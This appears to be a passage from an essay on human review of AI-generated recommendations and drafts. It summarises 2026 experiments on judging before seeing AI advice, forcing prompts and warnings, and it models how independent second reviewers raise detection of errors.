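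The 30-second wait would add more than eight hours to the review of 1,000 claims. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the study gives no reason to prefer the wait to asking for an initial answer.

Yan tested this order on trainee teachers in China in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026). The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and the reason for it. One group recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. Another saw the recommendation first, recorded a judgment and could then revise it, so both groups had a chance to reconsider. The main analysis covered 218 people, including a third group that had no AI.

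When the recommendation was misleading, judging before seeing it almost doubled the odds of a correct answer (odds ratio 1.9). If 40% of those who saw the recommendation first had answered correctly, for example, 56% of those who judged first would have done so. With good recommendations, the odds ratio was 0.82 (95% interval 0.60 to 1.13), which was not statistically significant but leaves a real loss possible. If 80% would otherwise have answered correctly, an odds ratio of 0.82 would reduce that to 77%. With these example figures, the procedure would lower overall accuracy whenever fewer than about one in six recommendations was misleading. It could still be worthwhile if accepting bad advice did much more harm than rejecting good advice.

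An accurate AI makes this trade-off more important. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. They either saw its advice immediately or had to ask for it, which they did for about a quarter of the pairs. Having to ask slightly lowered accuracy where the AI was right and seemed to raise it where the AI was wrong, though the increase was not significant by itself. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

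A prompt to think critically may do even less. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and the drafts based on them. Three of the five plans contained one planted error, such as a missing step. Some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither. Those who considered assumptions accepted fewer faulty outputs than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from people without prompts. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between tasks and people, the assumptions prompt was associated with less than half the odds of a correct verdict. The researchers recommend this prompt, but their evidence for it is weak.

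Forcing does not work in every field either. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. De Jong (2026) adds in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mainly tested such measures within single sessions. After a month, a reviewer may type anything into the box just to see the AI's answer.

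Forming a full independent judgment of a long draft would mean redoing the AI's work, but a reviewer can record a few important conclusions before reading it. A clinician could write down the current medicines and the reason for the latest change before opening the AI's summary. This takes a minute or two and gives the clinician something to compare with the summary, but it doesn't help with the parts that those notes don't cover.

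### Better judgment or more suspicion

Reviewers can accept fewer wrong claims without judging claims any better. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in a medical setting and found that such warnings made people adopt less of an AI system's bias. That could be valuable, but a general warning contains no evidence about which claims are wrong, so it may only shift reviewers' criterion, making them more likely to reject any claim, right or wrong.

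Source links and executable tests can provide the evidence that a warning lacks. A link raises sensitivity if it opens the relevant line and the reviewer compares that line with the claim. If the reviewer is reassured just because a link is there, it only makes them more willing to accept claims, true or false. Software can check that a quotation appears in the linked source, which would expose invented quotations but not misleading ones taken out of context.

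A test raises sensitivity when correct and incorrect programs would give different results on its input. The refund test for the faulty billing code does this, and checking whether the total is $0 is easier than judging the code by reading it. The reviewer should work out the expected result from the requirements, because an AI that misunderstood the task may write the same mistake into the test.

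A second reviewer can raise sensitivity without any new tool, provided the two work separately. Suppose each rejects 70% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. The table compares two such reviewers with a single reviewer who has only become more willing to reject claims.

| Arrangement | Wrong claims rejected | Right claims rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion |
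|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| One more suspicious reviewer | 91% | 32% | 1.81 | −0.44 |
| Two reviewers, reject if either objects | 91% | 19% | 2.22 | −0.23 |
| Two reviewers, reject only if both object | 49% | 1% | 2.30 | 1.18 |

A second opinion raises sensitivity, while the rule for combining the two verdicts mainly sets the criterion. If a missed error is much worse than an unnecessary check, one objection should be enough to trigger a check. Requiring both reviewers to object would let through more errors than using a single reviewer.

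How much a second reviewer should read depends on where the first one fails. The reviewer with an S of 0.60 and a D of 0.80 catches 48 of 100 errors and wrongly accepts another 12 after noticing them. If this reviewer lists every passage that raised a doubt, a colleague with the same judgment could check only those passages and catch about ten of the 12, bringing the total to 58. A second full review would bring the total to 73, because it also covers the 40 errors the first reviewer never noticed, but it takes as long as the first.

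Even 73% is optimistic, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. In the earlier mixture of blatant and subtle errors, a single reviewer also catches 48%, but two catch only 62%. Fluent, well-argued errors probably belong in the subtle half, where two reviewers catch just 28%. For those errors, a second reviewer will probably help more by checking the sources or running different tests than by reading the same draft and explanation.
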